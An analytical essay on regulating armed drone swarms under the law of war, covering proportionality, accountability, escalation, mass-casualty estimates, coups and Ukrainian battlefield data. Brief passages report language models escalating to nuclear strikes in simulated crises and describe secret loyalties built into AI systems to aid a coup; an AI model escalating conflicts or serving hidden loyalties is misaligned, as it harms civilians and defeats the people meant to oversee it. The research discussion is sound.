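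Correlated errors are also easier to stop. Suppose the swarm has to pause after ten strikes while a person checks what it has hit. In the snow, those ten strikes would include at least one error 99.9 per cent of the time, so the operator could stop the attack after about five wrongful strikes instead of 100. If the errors were independent, the same check would find one only about 10 per cent of the time. A pause needs a working link and gives the enemy time to react, but it would help the commander meet the duty to call off an unlawful attack. The ICRC insists that this duty continues after launch and that instructions given in advance are not enough alone.

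### One attack or many

The rules on proportionality apply to each "attack", which the protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, calls the attack the basic unit for many targeting duties and notes that interpretations of the term differ. For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC counts each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, but considers them all to begin when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the swarm over the town carries out 200 attacks that began at the same moment. The alternative is to treat the whole operation as one attack.

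Whether a swarm operation counts as one attack or several can decide whether a strike is lawful. Suppose a swarm is sent to destroy 12 armoured vehicles. Eleven are in open fields, and the twelfth is parked beside a block of flats, where the commander expects a strike to kill six civilians. If the operation is one attack, the commander weighs six deaths against the destruction of all 12 vehicles. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs the same six deaths against the destruction of the twelfth vehicle alone. A commander could reasonably accept the first and reject the second, so treating the operation as one attack can permit a strike that would be excessive on its own.

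Several states, including France, Germany and Britain, say attackers should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve a common purpose, such as destroying the radars of a single air-defence system, provided the attack has defined limits. Strikes on twelve vehicles that happen to be in the same search area don't qualify.

The ICRC's approach is better for swarms, because otherwise a commander could justify almost any strike by enlarging the operation. Under this approach, the commander has to exclude any street with flats before launch or require a person to approve strikes there, because software that assigns each drone to the nearest vehicle doesn't account for people living nearby.

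### Pollard's bombardment argument

Another argument would restrict swarms in towns even if they are accurate. The protocol forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. Pollard argues in *Regulating armed swarms under international law* (2024) that a swarm can count as a bombardment under the ordinary meaning of the protocol's words. Pollard's earlier abstract in *New Technologies in International Law* (2023) cites a definition of bombardment as a continuous attack with bombs, shells or other missiles. Pollard assesses the swarm when a commander authorises its deployment, and concludes that many deployments would be unlawful.

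Pollard's abstracts cite Article 51(5)(b) of the protocol, which is the proportionality rule. The argument makes more sense as a claim about the bombardment rule in Article 51(5)(a), whose wording the 2023 abstract paraphrases. A bombardment that breaks 51(5)(a) is illegal however great the military advantage, whereas 51(5)(b) requires the attacker to weigh harm against advantage. Wood makes the opposite mistake and cites the proportionality rule as 51(5)(a).

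The main difficulty in applying the rule against area bombardment is showing that a swarm treats separate objectives as one. Area bombing endangers civilians because bombs also fall on the houses between the targets, but a swarm that finds two tanks in different streets and hits only the tanks has treated them separately. The dictionary definition of "bombardment" is a lesser difficulty, since the rule covers bombardment "by any methods or means".

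A supporter of Pollard could answer that the commander gave one order for the whole town and that software separated the targets only later. This works if the deployment is a single attack, but the ICRC believes each engagement is a separate attack with its own objective, which would leave the bombardment rule little to apply to. Pollard has a partial precedent in a 1996 protocol that applies the ban on area bombardment to mines, which also strike without a person choosing the target. But states wrote that ban into the protocol explicitly, so it doesn't prove that the general rule covers swarms.

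Pollard is particularly worried that a commander might order a swarm to kill all males of military age. That order would be illegal even without the bombardment rule, because many of those men would be civilians. The argument from that rule is most useful when a swarm hunts tanks in a town, because the tanks are lawful targets and any objection must be to the method of attack. In the 2023 conference paper *Regulating armed drone swarms under international law*, Pollard concedes that the argument can't support an absolute prohibition. It also wouldn't affect swarms used at sea or in an empty valley.

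### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Critics argue that nobody can be held responsible when a swarm hits the wrong target, because nobody chose it. The state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its forces, but convicting an individual is harder because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge.

Wood replies that a drone is not an agent but carries out a process that a person started, so the attack is the act of whoever deployed it. This identifies a person, but doesn't show that the person is guilty. Wood cites a principle from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who launches 200 engagements after reading that the error rate is 1 per cent knows to expect about two mistakes. If a swarm instead fails in the snow after 20 trials without an error, the commander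 had no such warning, and investigators should look at the people who designed the trials and approved the weapon.

How the drones reach decisions also affects who is responsible. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli compares three designs. In the first, each drone engages only when its own targeting threshold is met and a person has confirmed the strike, so investigators can follow the confirmations. In the second, the swarm succeeds as a group and accepts the loss of many drones, which spreads responsibility across the whole operation. The third concentrates the decision in a lead drone, but every follower inherits its mistakes. *Combat Drones* (2018) raises the question of whether a swarm's chain of command could include the "reasonable military commander" whom lawyers use as a standard. A lead drone can't fill that role, because no court can punish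 it. The person who set its parameters might be able to, if that person understood what the followers would do.

Detailed logs help, but Oktenli warns that they contain only what the swarm recorded. If an enemy slowly corrupts the data over several weeks, the log may look consistent while the swarm attacks the wrong things. Oktenli therefore wants the legal review before deployment to establish where human judgement enters each mode of operation, which would make it much easier to hold someone responsible. A government that can't say who made the relevant decisions has a good reason not to deploy the swarm. Boulanin and colleagues consider the use of a weapon lawful only if its effects can be traced back to people.

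### The dignity objection

Some critics would object even to a swarm that never made a mistake. They argue that killing a person because sensor readings matched a stored profile violates that person's dignity when no human has considered whether the person should die. The ICRC shares the concern about machines making life-and-death decisions, but its legal paper does not cover the ethics or the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience".

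The usual reply is that soldiers have long killed people without considering them individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and death by shellfire is not obviously more dignified than death by an autonomous weapon. But the gunner has chosen that trench at that moment, while the user of an autonomous swarm may have chosen only a target description and an area.

Whether this difference matters depends on whether human judgement is valuable in itself or only as a way of preventing unlawful harm, which no field trial can settle. The objection gives some support to a ban on swarms that target people, but it is harder to apply to swarms that attack only equipment. A tank's crew also die without anyone having considered them, so a critic who accepts strikes on tanks has to explain why the crew's dignity counts for less. The difficulty of recognising civilians and wounded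 or surrendering soldiers is therefore a stronger argument than dignity for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

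## Mass killing, escalation and seizure of power

The law of war applies to each attack separately, so a swarm's size alone seldom makes it unlawful. Some critics think size is the main danger. They fear that huge armed swarms could kill as many people as a chemical or nuclear weapon, turn a border incident into a war before anyone could stop it, or let a handful of people take over a country.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

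Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, answers yes for one kind of swarm: an armed one that moves and selects targets without a person. The argument has four premises:

1. The harm a swarm can do grows with the number of drones, and the number can rise past any death toll that might define mass destruction.
2. People can't control a very large swarm drone by drone, so it will have to select its own targets.
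3. Software can't yet reliably tell civilians from fighters.
4. A weapon that can kill on a large scale and can't spare civilians belongs with weapons of mass destruction.

The first premise is true, but it also applies to crewed weapons. Kallenborn's example is 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles, and 10,000 crewed bombers would pass the same test. Autonomous swarms differ because they need fewer people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues wrote that "essentially unlimited numbers can be launched by a small number of people", in a passage quoted on the blog *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). If one reviewer can handle six drones, 10,000 drones need about 1,700 reviewers, whereas a fully autonomous swarm needs none.

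Somebody still has to build, store, arm and transport the drones. Even Ukraine's raid with 117 drones took eighteen months to plan. Autonomy removes the need for pilots, which saves a lot of work, but much of the other work grows with the number of drones.

The third premise is the most dated. Kallenborn relied partly on a 2012 forecast by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thought that within 50 years machines might have a limited ability to distinguish combatants from civilians in narrow circumstances. But better recognition would not make a swarm safer if its user wanted to kill civilians. Kallenborn warns that software could pick out people by visible ethnic features, which might attract a genocidal government. Such a government could do more harm with an accurate swarm than with an inaccurate one, so the argument is stronger without the third premise.

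Whether a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction also depends on the definition. Kallenborn cites a review by Seth Carus that found 20 definitions in use by the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, such as nuclear, biological and chemical, and so exclude a swarm armed with ordinary explosives. Others go by the effect, which would include a large enough swarm but also the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kallenborn therefore compares swarms directly with traditional weapons of mass destruction. He finds that swarms match them in potential harm and, for now, in the danger to civilians, but kill differently, because drones use ordinary bullets and explosives.

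Calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction would have limited legal effect. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty forbid states from placing such weapons in orbit or on the ocean floor, but neither stops a state from owning a swarm. The political effect could be larger. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 per cent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63 per cent said they would support it if the government there used chemical weapons on its people. Such a reaction might deter attackers, but it could also help a government win support for an unwise war. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, which supports the term, concedes that many people can't separate it from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

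The label also doesn't distinguish swarms by size. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, Kallenborn suggests that 10,000 drones attacking civilians might justify outside intervention, while two drones attacking a military base in wartime probably would not. Both would be weapons of mass destruction under the proposed classification.

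### How many drones mass killing would take

Swarms have little explosive power compared with nuclear weapons. Ten thousand drones carrying one kilogram of explosive each would deliver ten tonnes, about half the yield of the smallest nuclear weapons in Kallenborn's range. Matching the Hiroshima bomb's yield of roughly 15,000 tonnes would take 15 million such drones, one and a half times the number Ukraine expects to make in 2026.

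But weight is a misleading measure, because a nuclear weapon spreads its energy over a whole area while a drone can fly to one person. Kallenborn's figures put the deaths at Hiroshima between 90,000 and 146,000. The number of drones needed to kill that many depends mostly on how many of them get through:

| Share of drones that kill one person | Drones for 1,000 deaths | Drones for 90,000 deaths |
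|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9,000,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 900,000 |
| 75% | about 1,300 | 120,000 |

No one knows which row is realistic for an attack on a city. The hit rates reported for Ukraine's self-guiding drones are close to the last row, but pilots chose those targets, and a hit doesn't always kill.

The best-known estimate of how many people a drone swarm could kill comes from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 fictional film by Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In the film, a salesman says that $25 million of drones could wipe out half a city. At $100 each, that buys 250,000 drones, enough to kill half the people in a city of 500,000 if every drone kills one person. A sceptical commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an online forum post, pointed out that drones at that price flew only about 100 metres. Those with a range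 of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, the same money buys 25,000 drones. If one in ten kills somebody, 2,500 people die. That would still be an atrocity, but the death toll is 1 per cent of the film's figure.

The prices date from about 2020, and mass production may have lowered them since. The sceptic's other points depend less on price. At 20 kilometres an hour, drones released from one place need half an hour to reach everyone within ten kilometres. By then the explosions would have alerted people, most of whom would already be indoors or could get inside. The post's author replied that this assumes that defences improve while weapons do not, and that even a successful defence would be costly and frightening to live with.

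Defences against drones include jammers, microwave weapons, guns and nets. Kallenborn cites an inventory of 537 products for countering aerial drones. Few of them protect ordinary streets, though, and Kallenborn expects swarms to do the most harm to crowds and scattered infantry, who have little defence against aircraft of any kind.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots* and terrorist access

The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. In it, tiny drones use facial recognition to find people and kill them with a small explosive charge, and terrorists soon get hold of them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, called it "very much science fiction" in an article that CNAS (2017) excerpted. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions that Scharre rejected as questionable at best:

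- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Russell and colleagues replied that small killing drones were already in mass production, citing the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres. Russell later told the defence news site Breaking Defense that robotic tanks worried him less, since a tank costs about $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city.

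Events support Russell's view on production, since Ukraine alone makes millions of small drones, many of them armed. Scharre was right that governments would build them for use against armies and not as weapons of mass destruction, though the same factories could presumably make both. The evidence on defence is mixed. Jamming stops many piloted drones, but it would protect a city less well against autonomous ones.

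Scharre was more convincing about terrorists, although he also accepted that they already had access to the basic technology. Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul, according to Kallenborn. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries. The rebels claimed to have destroyed an air-defence launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation. Neither group is known to have had a true swarm, and Kallenborn could not find commercial software that let drones coordinate.

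That search is six years old, and Ukrainian units now use such software routinely, so a copy could leak or a sympathetic state could supply one. The number of drones needed is a bigger obstacle. In the forum debate, the sceptic argued that no terrorist group could manage the industrial project of producing hundreds of thousands of killing drones. The post's author largely agreed, and thought smaller states that make or buy the weapons posed the greater risk of attacks killing more than 1,000 people. *Swarming Drones*, a later book chapter by Kallenborn, also says that swarms need a strong industrial base. A group with 100 drones could still commit a massacre, though a group with rifles and a truck bomb could too.

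The mass-killing argument therefore supports a cap on numbers better than a total ban, since three drones bombing a trench are far below the scale it describes. The cap has to cover all the drones a user can launch at about the same time, or the user could evade it by dividing one large swarm into many small ones. Choosing the number is difficult, because the table's three rows give limits between 1,300 and 100,000 drones for the same 1,000 deaths, and better guidance would keep lowering the limit. A licence adds little protection against a government that intends to kill civilians, since that government issues its own licences. Licences for exports and coordination software could do more, by keeping large armed swarms from buyers who can't build them.

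### When swarms react to each other

People who fear escalation argue that opposing swarms will respond to each other within seconds, while leaders need minutes or hours to find out what happened and order a halt. If each side's software treats the other's response as a new attack, a small clash can grow into a war that neither government chose.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario of escalation in which rival states guard their borders with millions of drones. Leaders program red lines into the fleets to look tough in negotiations, and one violation triggers an automatic response that crosses another red line. The scenario is not a forecast, but it includes a plausible political motive for giving up control, because a threat is more believable if nobody can call it off.

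Such a chain escalates when each strike provokes more than one in return, on average. Suppose one drone strikes by mistake, and each swarm answers every strike with two of its own, two seconds later. The total reaches 63 strikes after ten seconds and 2,047 after 20, by which time a person who needs ten seconds to review a strike has reviewed two. If each swarm answers a strike with only one, the total after 20 seconds is 11. If the swarms answer only half of all strikes, with one strike each, the exchange ends after an average of two strikes.

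A limit on engagements also ends the doubling exchange. If each swarm may make 40 strikes, the exchange stops at 80 in total. If only one side has the limit, it stops at 120, and the limited side makes 40 and suffers 80. An army therefore has a reason to accept the limit only if its rival does, and it can't easily see what limits the rival has programmed.

Swarms could also escalate a conflict without malfunctioning. Burgess Laird describes several ways this could happen in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A state that fears a sudden swarm attack may strike first. Fighting may move too fast for political decisions, leaving no time for diplomacy. Software may treat an enemy's deliberate pause as a weakness to exploit.

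Laird's remaining route involves nuclear weapons, and he thinks it may concern policymakers most. In his example, NATO uses swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad as part of a campaign to drive invading forces out of the Baltic states. Russia's nuclear forces may depend on the same networks, so Moscow could mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm it, and could use its nuclear weapons while it still can. Reviewing each strike would not remove this danger, which exists even if every drone hits its intended target. But ordinary missiles could hit the same air-defence radars, so the example is a better argument for restricting targets than for restricting swarms.

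The sceptic in the forum debate thought incidents would be less likely to escalate if the first losses were machines. A government can accept the loss of a drone more easily than the death of a pilot. But the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, expects American leaders to limit their use of autonomous weapons around Taiwan because the weapons might cause escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* holds that the effect of AI on stability will ultimately depend on whether states can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. If that is right, swarms that can't threaten that ability would be less dangerous than Laird fears.

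### What wargames can show

No two true swarms are known to have fought each other, so most of the evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes the wargame most relevant to the argument. The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All of them had autonomous weapons. The players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, and the speed of the weapons then led to unintended escalation.

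The lead author, Yuna Wong, said in an interview with RAND, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other while nobody cared. Instead the fighting in the game killed people, and "it was a different game after that". This is modest evidence against the hope that a crisis will stay calm if only machines are lost, because fighting that starts between machines may go on to kill people.

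RAND calls its report exploratory. No real swarm takes part in a tabletop game, so the people who design and run it decide how quickly and aggressively the machines act. The game can show that a route to war is conceivable and that experienced players might miss it, but not how often real swarms would take that route.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticises earlier work on this ground and reports two controlled exercises from 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security and advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, in a crisis with its rival, Purple. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups, only one of which knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The groups' first-round choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of players in each group combined diplomatic, economic, military or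 information measures.

CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the exercises don't support a conclusion that strong. With only 29 players, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Purple's moves were also fixed in advance to make the crisis worse, so Green's choices could not provoke or calm Purple. And the exercises tested how people respond to a rival's AI, not how machines respond to each other, which is the concern with swarms.

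A larger experiment involved a weapon more like an armed swarm. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 experts in 48 teams advising the American president during a simulated confrontation near Taiwan. The teams set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers varied how accurate the teams were told it was and how well its crew was trained, but neither made a detectable difference to the teams' recommendations. The president in the game then used the weapon anyway, and it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia.

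The script required the misfire, so the game provides no evidence of how often a weapon fails. The lack of difference between the teams is more worrying, because a less accurate weapon should ideally have stricter rules. With about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training, the game could have missed a small effect. But if commanders pay little attention to test results, an outside authority has a reason to set a minimum standard of accuracy for them.

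Other researchers had language models play the leaders. All five models in an experiment by Rivera and colleagues escalated, sometimes unpredictably and occasionally to nuclear weapons, according to a summary by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results for 12 newer models. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* describes crises simulated by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. The AI players in these simulations used tactical nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, according to an article by two analysts at a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

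In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result. Their AI players twice found a way out of a border crisis between nuclear powers. In a third version, they told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes. They suspect that the goal caused the change but admit they can't prove it from a few runs. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

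The language-model games have little bearing on swarms, because advising a president is a different job from dividing targets among drones. They would matter more if a commander used a language model to plan a swarm's mission, and League and Dawson's result suggests that the wording of the objective would then need as much care as the choice of model. League and Dawson also criticize games with human players, because most of the ones they reviewed that were presented as analytic had too few runs or controls, and because games push players to act when real leaders might wait.

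The case for limiting escalation therefore rests more on reasoning about speed than on game results. It supports licences with strict operating limits, especially a cap on engagements, a pause after the first exchange and a ban on automatic retaliation against another state's forces. A total ban would also remove interceptors that attack only incoming drones, though these interceptors are much less likely to start a war. A cap on the number of drones would help less than a cap on strikes, because even a small swarm can start a chain of escalation.

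Rivals would also need to agree on how their uncrewed forces behave near each other. According to Breaking Defense (2024), existing maritime rules and agreements between the United States and China either leave out uncrewed vessels or require precautions they can't take, such as keeping a lookout on board. The retired submarine commander Tom Shugart drafted possible new rules, and a group of experts tested them in a tabletop exercise. Such agreements could cover warnings, minimum distances and a way to tell the other side that a strike was a mistake.

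### Force without soldiers

A drone swarm that cannot be used against another country may still be useful against people at home. People trying to take power by force have usually needed many others to obey them, and some may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Armed swarms could remove this check because a few people can direct them and the software cannot be swayed by moral appeals.

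*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could have AI systems built to obey him personally, an insider could build a secret loyalty into them, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable systems. The plotters would not have to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out.

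Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the same fear in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagined millions or even billions of armed drones, directed by powerful AI, that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. His main worry was that too few people would control them. But he thought democracies have legitimate defensive uses for such weapons, so he called for caution and stronger oversight, possibly by branches of government other than the executive.

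Armies dislike reviewing every strike because it takes so many people, but those people are also a safeguard against a coup. By the staffing figures for human review, a ruler who wants to use 10,000 drones against a crowd needs about 1,700 reviewers to approve the strikes, and any of them can refuse or warn others. With one commander for every 100 drones, as in the OFFSET exercise, the ruler needs 100 commanders. A fully autonomous swarm might need only a few people.

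Human review is an imperfect safeguard. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but other officers obeyed and the killing went ahead. A plotter can also choose loyal reviewers, though it is harder to find 1,700 loyal people and keep them quiet than to do the same with five.

A stronger objection is that drones able to kill people still can't govern a country. A new regime has to collect taxes, run power stations and make arrests, and the workers it relies on can strike. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over much civilian work as well, which would answer the objection, but then the danger comes from AI in general, and restricting swarms would deal with only part of it. The swarms in use in 2026 are also far from replacing an army. Ukraine's teams need three people for three drones, and even a much better swarm would depend on technicians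 who could disable it.

Who sets the limits also matters. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict lawful uses of its technology. That position has a good democratic justification, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. But a government planning a coup may itself decide what is lawful.

For the same reason, an ordinary national licence gives poor protection. The executive could license its own swarm and ignore the conditions. The argument supports a cap on how many armed drones any one chain of command can control, with the rest under separate services, and a ban on using autonomous swarms against people inside the country. Parliament or a court would have to approve exceptions. A total ban on armed swarms would protect citizens better if the government obeyed it, but would also remove swarms that guard a border and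 pose little threat to a capital hundreds of kilometres away.

### Hijacked and malfunctioning swarms

Someone outside the chain of command could also try to take over a swarm. Wilson and Donnelly (2026) write that cyber operations increasingly aim to hijack, misdirect or disable autonomous drones before they reach their targets. Kallenborn lists the same techniques mainly as defences. An enemy might break into the control system, feed the drones false data or exploit their decision rules to lure them into a bad position. Kallenborn counts this risk among the reasons armies may hesitate to give swarms full autonomy.

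Writers on swarms pay less attention to software that pursues aims nobody gave it. Kallenborn's "rogue swarm" results from a coding error rather than a hidden plan. It kills friendly troops, or strays into a neighbouring country and draws that country into the war. The system is so complex that its makers can't easily tell an accidental fault from one that an enemy planted. More general AI in command of a swarm would raise harder problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

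Hijacking and malfunction are good reasons to require a licence with security conditions. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn suggests that control systems should verify the operator's identity and use equipment with no network connection to authorise firing. The licensing authority could also require a separate key for each group of drones, so that an intruder who stole one key would control, for example, 100 drones instead of a whole fleet of 10,000. Separate keys would not help if all the drones ran the same faulty program, so the largest fleets should also use software from more than one supplier.

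## The military case against restrictions

Restrictions on armed swarms can cause deaths as well as prevent them. If a drone waits for an approval that never arrives, the gun it was sent to destroy keeps firing. Opponents of restriction therefore want armies to decide for themselves how much autonomy they need. Much of their evidence comes from Ukraine, where drone crews face heavy jamming and an enemy with more soldiers.

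### Jamming and hit rates

In 2025 a Ukrainian pilot twice sent ordinary attack drones at a suspected Russian drone team in warehouses near the village of Borysivka, and Russian jammers stopped them. A second pilot then tried with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The pilot locked its camera on one building and let go of the controls. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

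Jamming is often worst just before impact. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone that needs approval at that point can't get it, so a law that required approval until the last second would let the enemy stop the attack by jamming.

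In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a volunteer, counted the results of a Ukrainian team that flew drones without AI guidance. The team hit the intended target on 43 per cent of sorties and lost 31 per cent to enemy jamming. If the jammed drones had done as well as the others, the hit rate would have been 62 per cent (43 ÷ 69). Better guidance would not have prevented the other failures, such as dead batteries and warheads that didn't explode.

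Most figures for terminal guidance, the software that flies a drone's last stretch, come from makers and users. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports one brigade's experience with the TFL-1 guidance module, and DroneXL (2026) cites a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee. The highest figure is for the Hornet, a longer-range drone from the Bumblebee's maker, and comes from a Russian Telegram channel quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026).

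| Drones | Who or what flies the last stretch | Share that hit | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | Pilot | 10–20% | CSIS interviews |
| Small attack drones, highly skilled pilots | Pilot | 30–50% | CSIS interviews |
| Jajcay's team, 2024–25 | Pilot | 43% | The team's own count |
| Small attack drones | Software | 70–80% | CSIS interviews |
| TFL-1, first 20 combat uses | Software | About 50% | The brigade |
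| Bumblebee | Software | Over 70% | The sales pamphlet |
| Hornet, 2026 | Software | Over 80% | Russian Telegram channel |

The TFL-1 module hit its target in all ten early trials but in only about half of its first 20 combat uses. With so few uses, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. The module's maker claims two to four times as many hits for about a tenth more money, but Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data.

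Ukraine has begun testing such products under common rules. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving armoured vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six hit it twice and won a recommendation for purchase. The standard is modest, because a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. The ministry also says successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, which shows wider use but not necessarily better aim.

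Technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. AI guidance probably helps average pilots most, and it helps all pilots when the link to the drone fails. Axe (2026) judges in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay.

### When the software has to choose

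Terminal guidance is separate from target selection. With The Fourth Law's guidance system, an operator designates a target from up to 1,000 metres away and the drone flies only the final approach itself, as DroneXL stresses. A licence could require a person to choose the target before the drone enters the jammed area, and the army would still keep most of the improvement shown in the table.

That compromise works less well at long range. A Hornet drone strikes at up to 200 kilometres an hour, so it needs at least half an hour to cover 100 kilometres. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 30 kilometres in that time, and the operator may lose contact with the drone before it finds the lorry. A Hornet costs about $6,000. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a general area and let AI direct them onto military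 targets (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. It is unclear how often the software chose the target. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the Hornet can select a target without a link to its pilot, but the maker would not discuss how the drone is piloted. InternetUA's summary of a New Scientist article from June 2026 describes a clearer case. A developer said that in an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier, drones lost contact after entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them on their own. Ukraine has not widely adopted that approach.

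Requiring a person to choose every target would probably prevent Ukraine from carrying out some of its long-range strikes on supply convoys. Terminal guidance alone can't make up for this military loss.

Armies have other ways to keep a person involved. Nobody can jam a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, though the cable snags on obstacles and the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to $2,500, according to The Kyiv Independent. Barros points out that jammers cover limited frequencies and areas and can't run around the clock.

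A licence could also let software choose targets within strict limits. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did so but relied on a map drawn by people. A map is an easier limit to set than a target profile, because armies also carry supplies in ordinary vans. Axe's article opens with a picture of a Hornet about to hit one. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone against friendly forces or civilians.

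Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish weapons that make the final target selection within limits people have set from those that become autonomous only as a fail-safe when the link breaks. Either kind can be a single drone. Jamming is a better argument for single autonomous drones than for swarms, because drones that share out targets also need links with each other. Those links are shorter and therefore harder to jam, but a Hornet operating alone doesn't need them.

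### Defence against a mass attack

Before September 2024, Russia launched about 130 Shahed attack drones a week, and at the peak six months later it launched about 1,100 a week, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. Roughly 110 a week got through. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that newer jet-powered versions reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour. At 600, a drone detected ten kilometres away arrives in one minute. If 50 arrive together and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the defenders need nine operators working without pause.

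Ukraine has so far responded by automating nearly everything except the decision to strike. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says one interceptor automates 95 per cent of the process, but an operator still selects the target with a click. In a New York Times report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026), software spotted a decoy long before the pilot could have. The pilot then ordered the interceptor to follow the decoy and, once it was close, to strike. An operator could also approve strikes on a whole incoming formation at once, so a larger raid need not require more decisions.

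Some raids may leave no time for human approval. Autonomous defence is then easy to justify, since the targets are machines and delay can kill people on the ground. The main danger is that it will shoot down crewed aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A defensive exemption should therefore cover only uncrewed objects heading for a protected area, and should require a person's approval wherever crewed aircraft may be flying.

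The same reasoning does not justify offensive swarms. An attacker chooses when to launch and can usually wait while someone checks the target. One exception is when the target is a launch vehicle that fires its drones and drives off within minutes. But a person who sees the vehicle can approve it as a target once and let the drones chase it, so the drones again need to be able to follow a target but not to select one.

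An exemption for defence would be hard to apply to particular aircraft. Rozouvan (2026), in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, reports that the Bumblebee attacks buildings in Ukraine and that the US Army has assessed it for reconnaissance and for stopping hostile drones, including by following them back to their operator. The exemption would have to depend on the target profiles in the software, because the airframe shows little about the mission.

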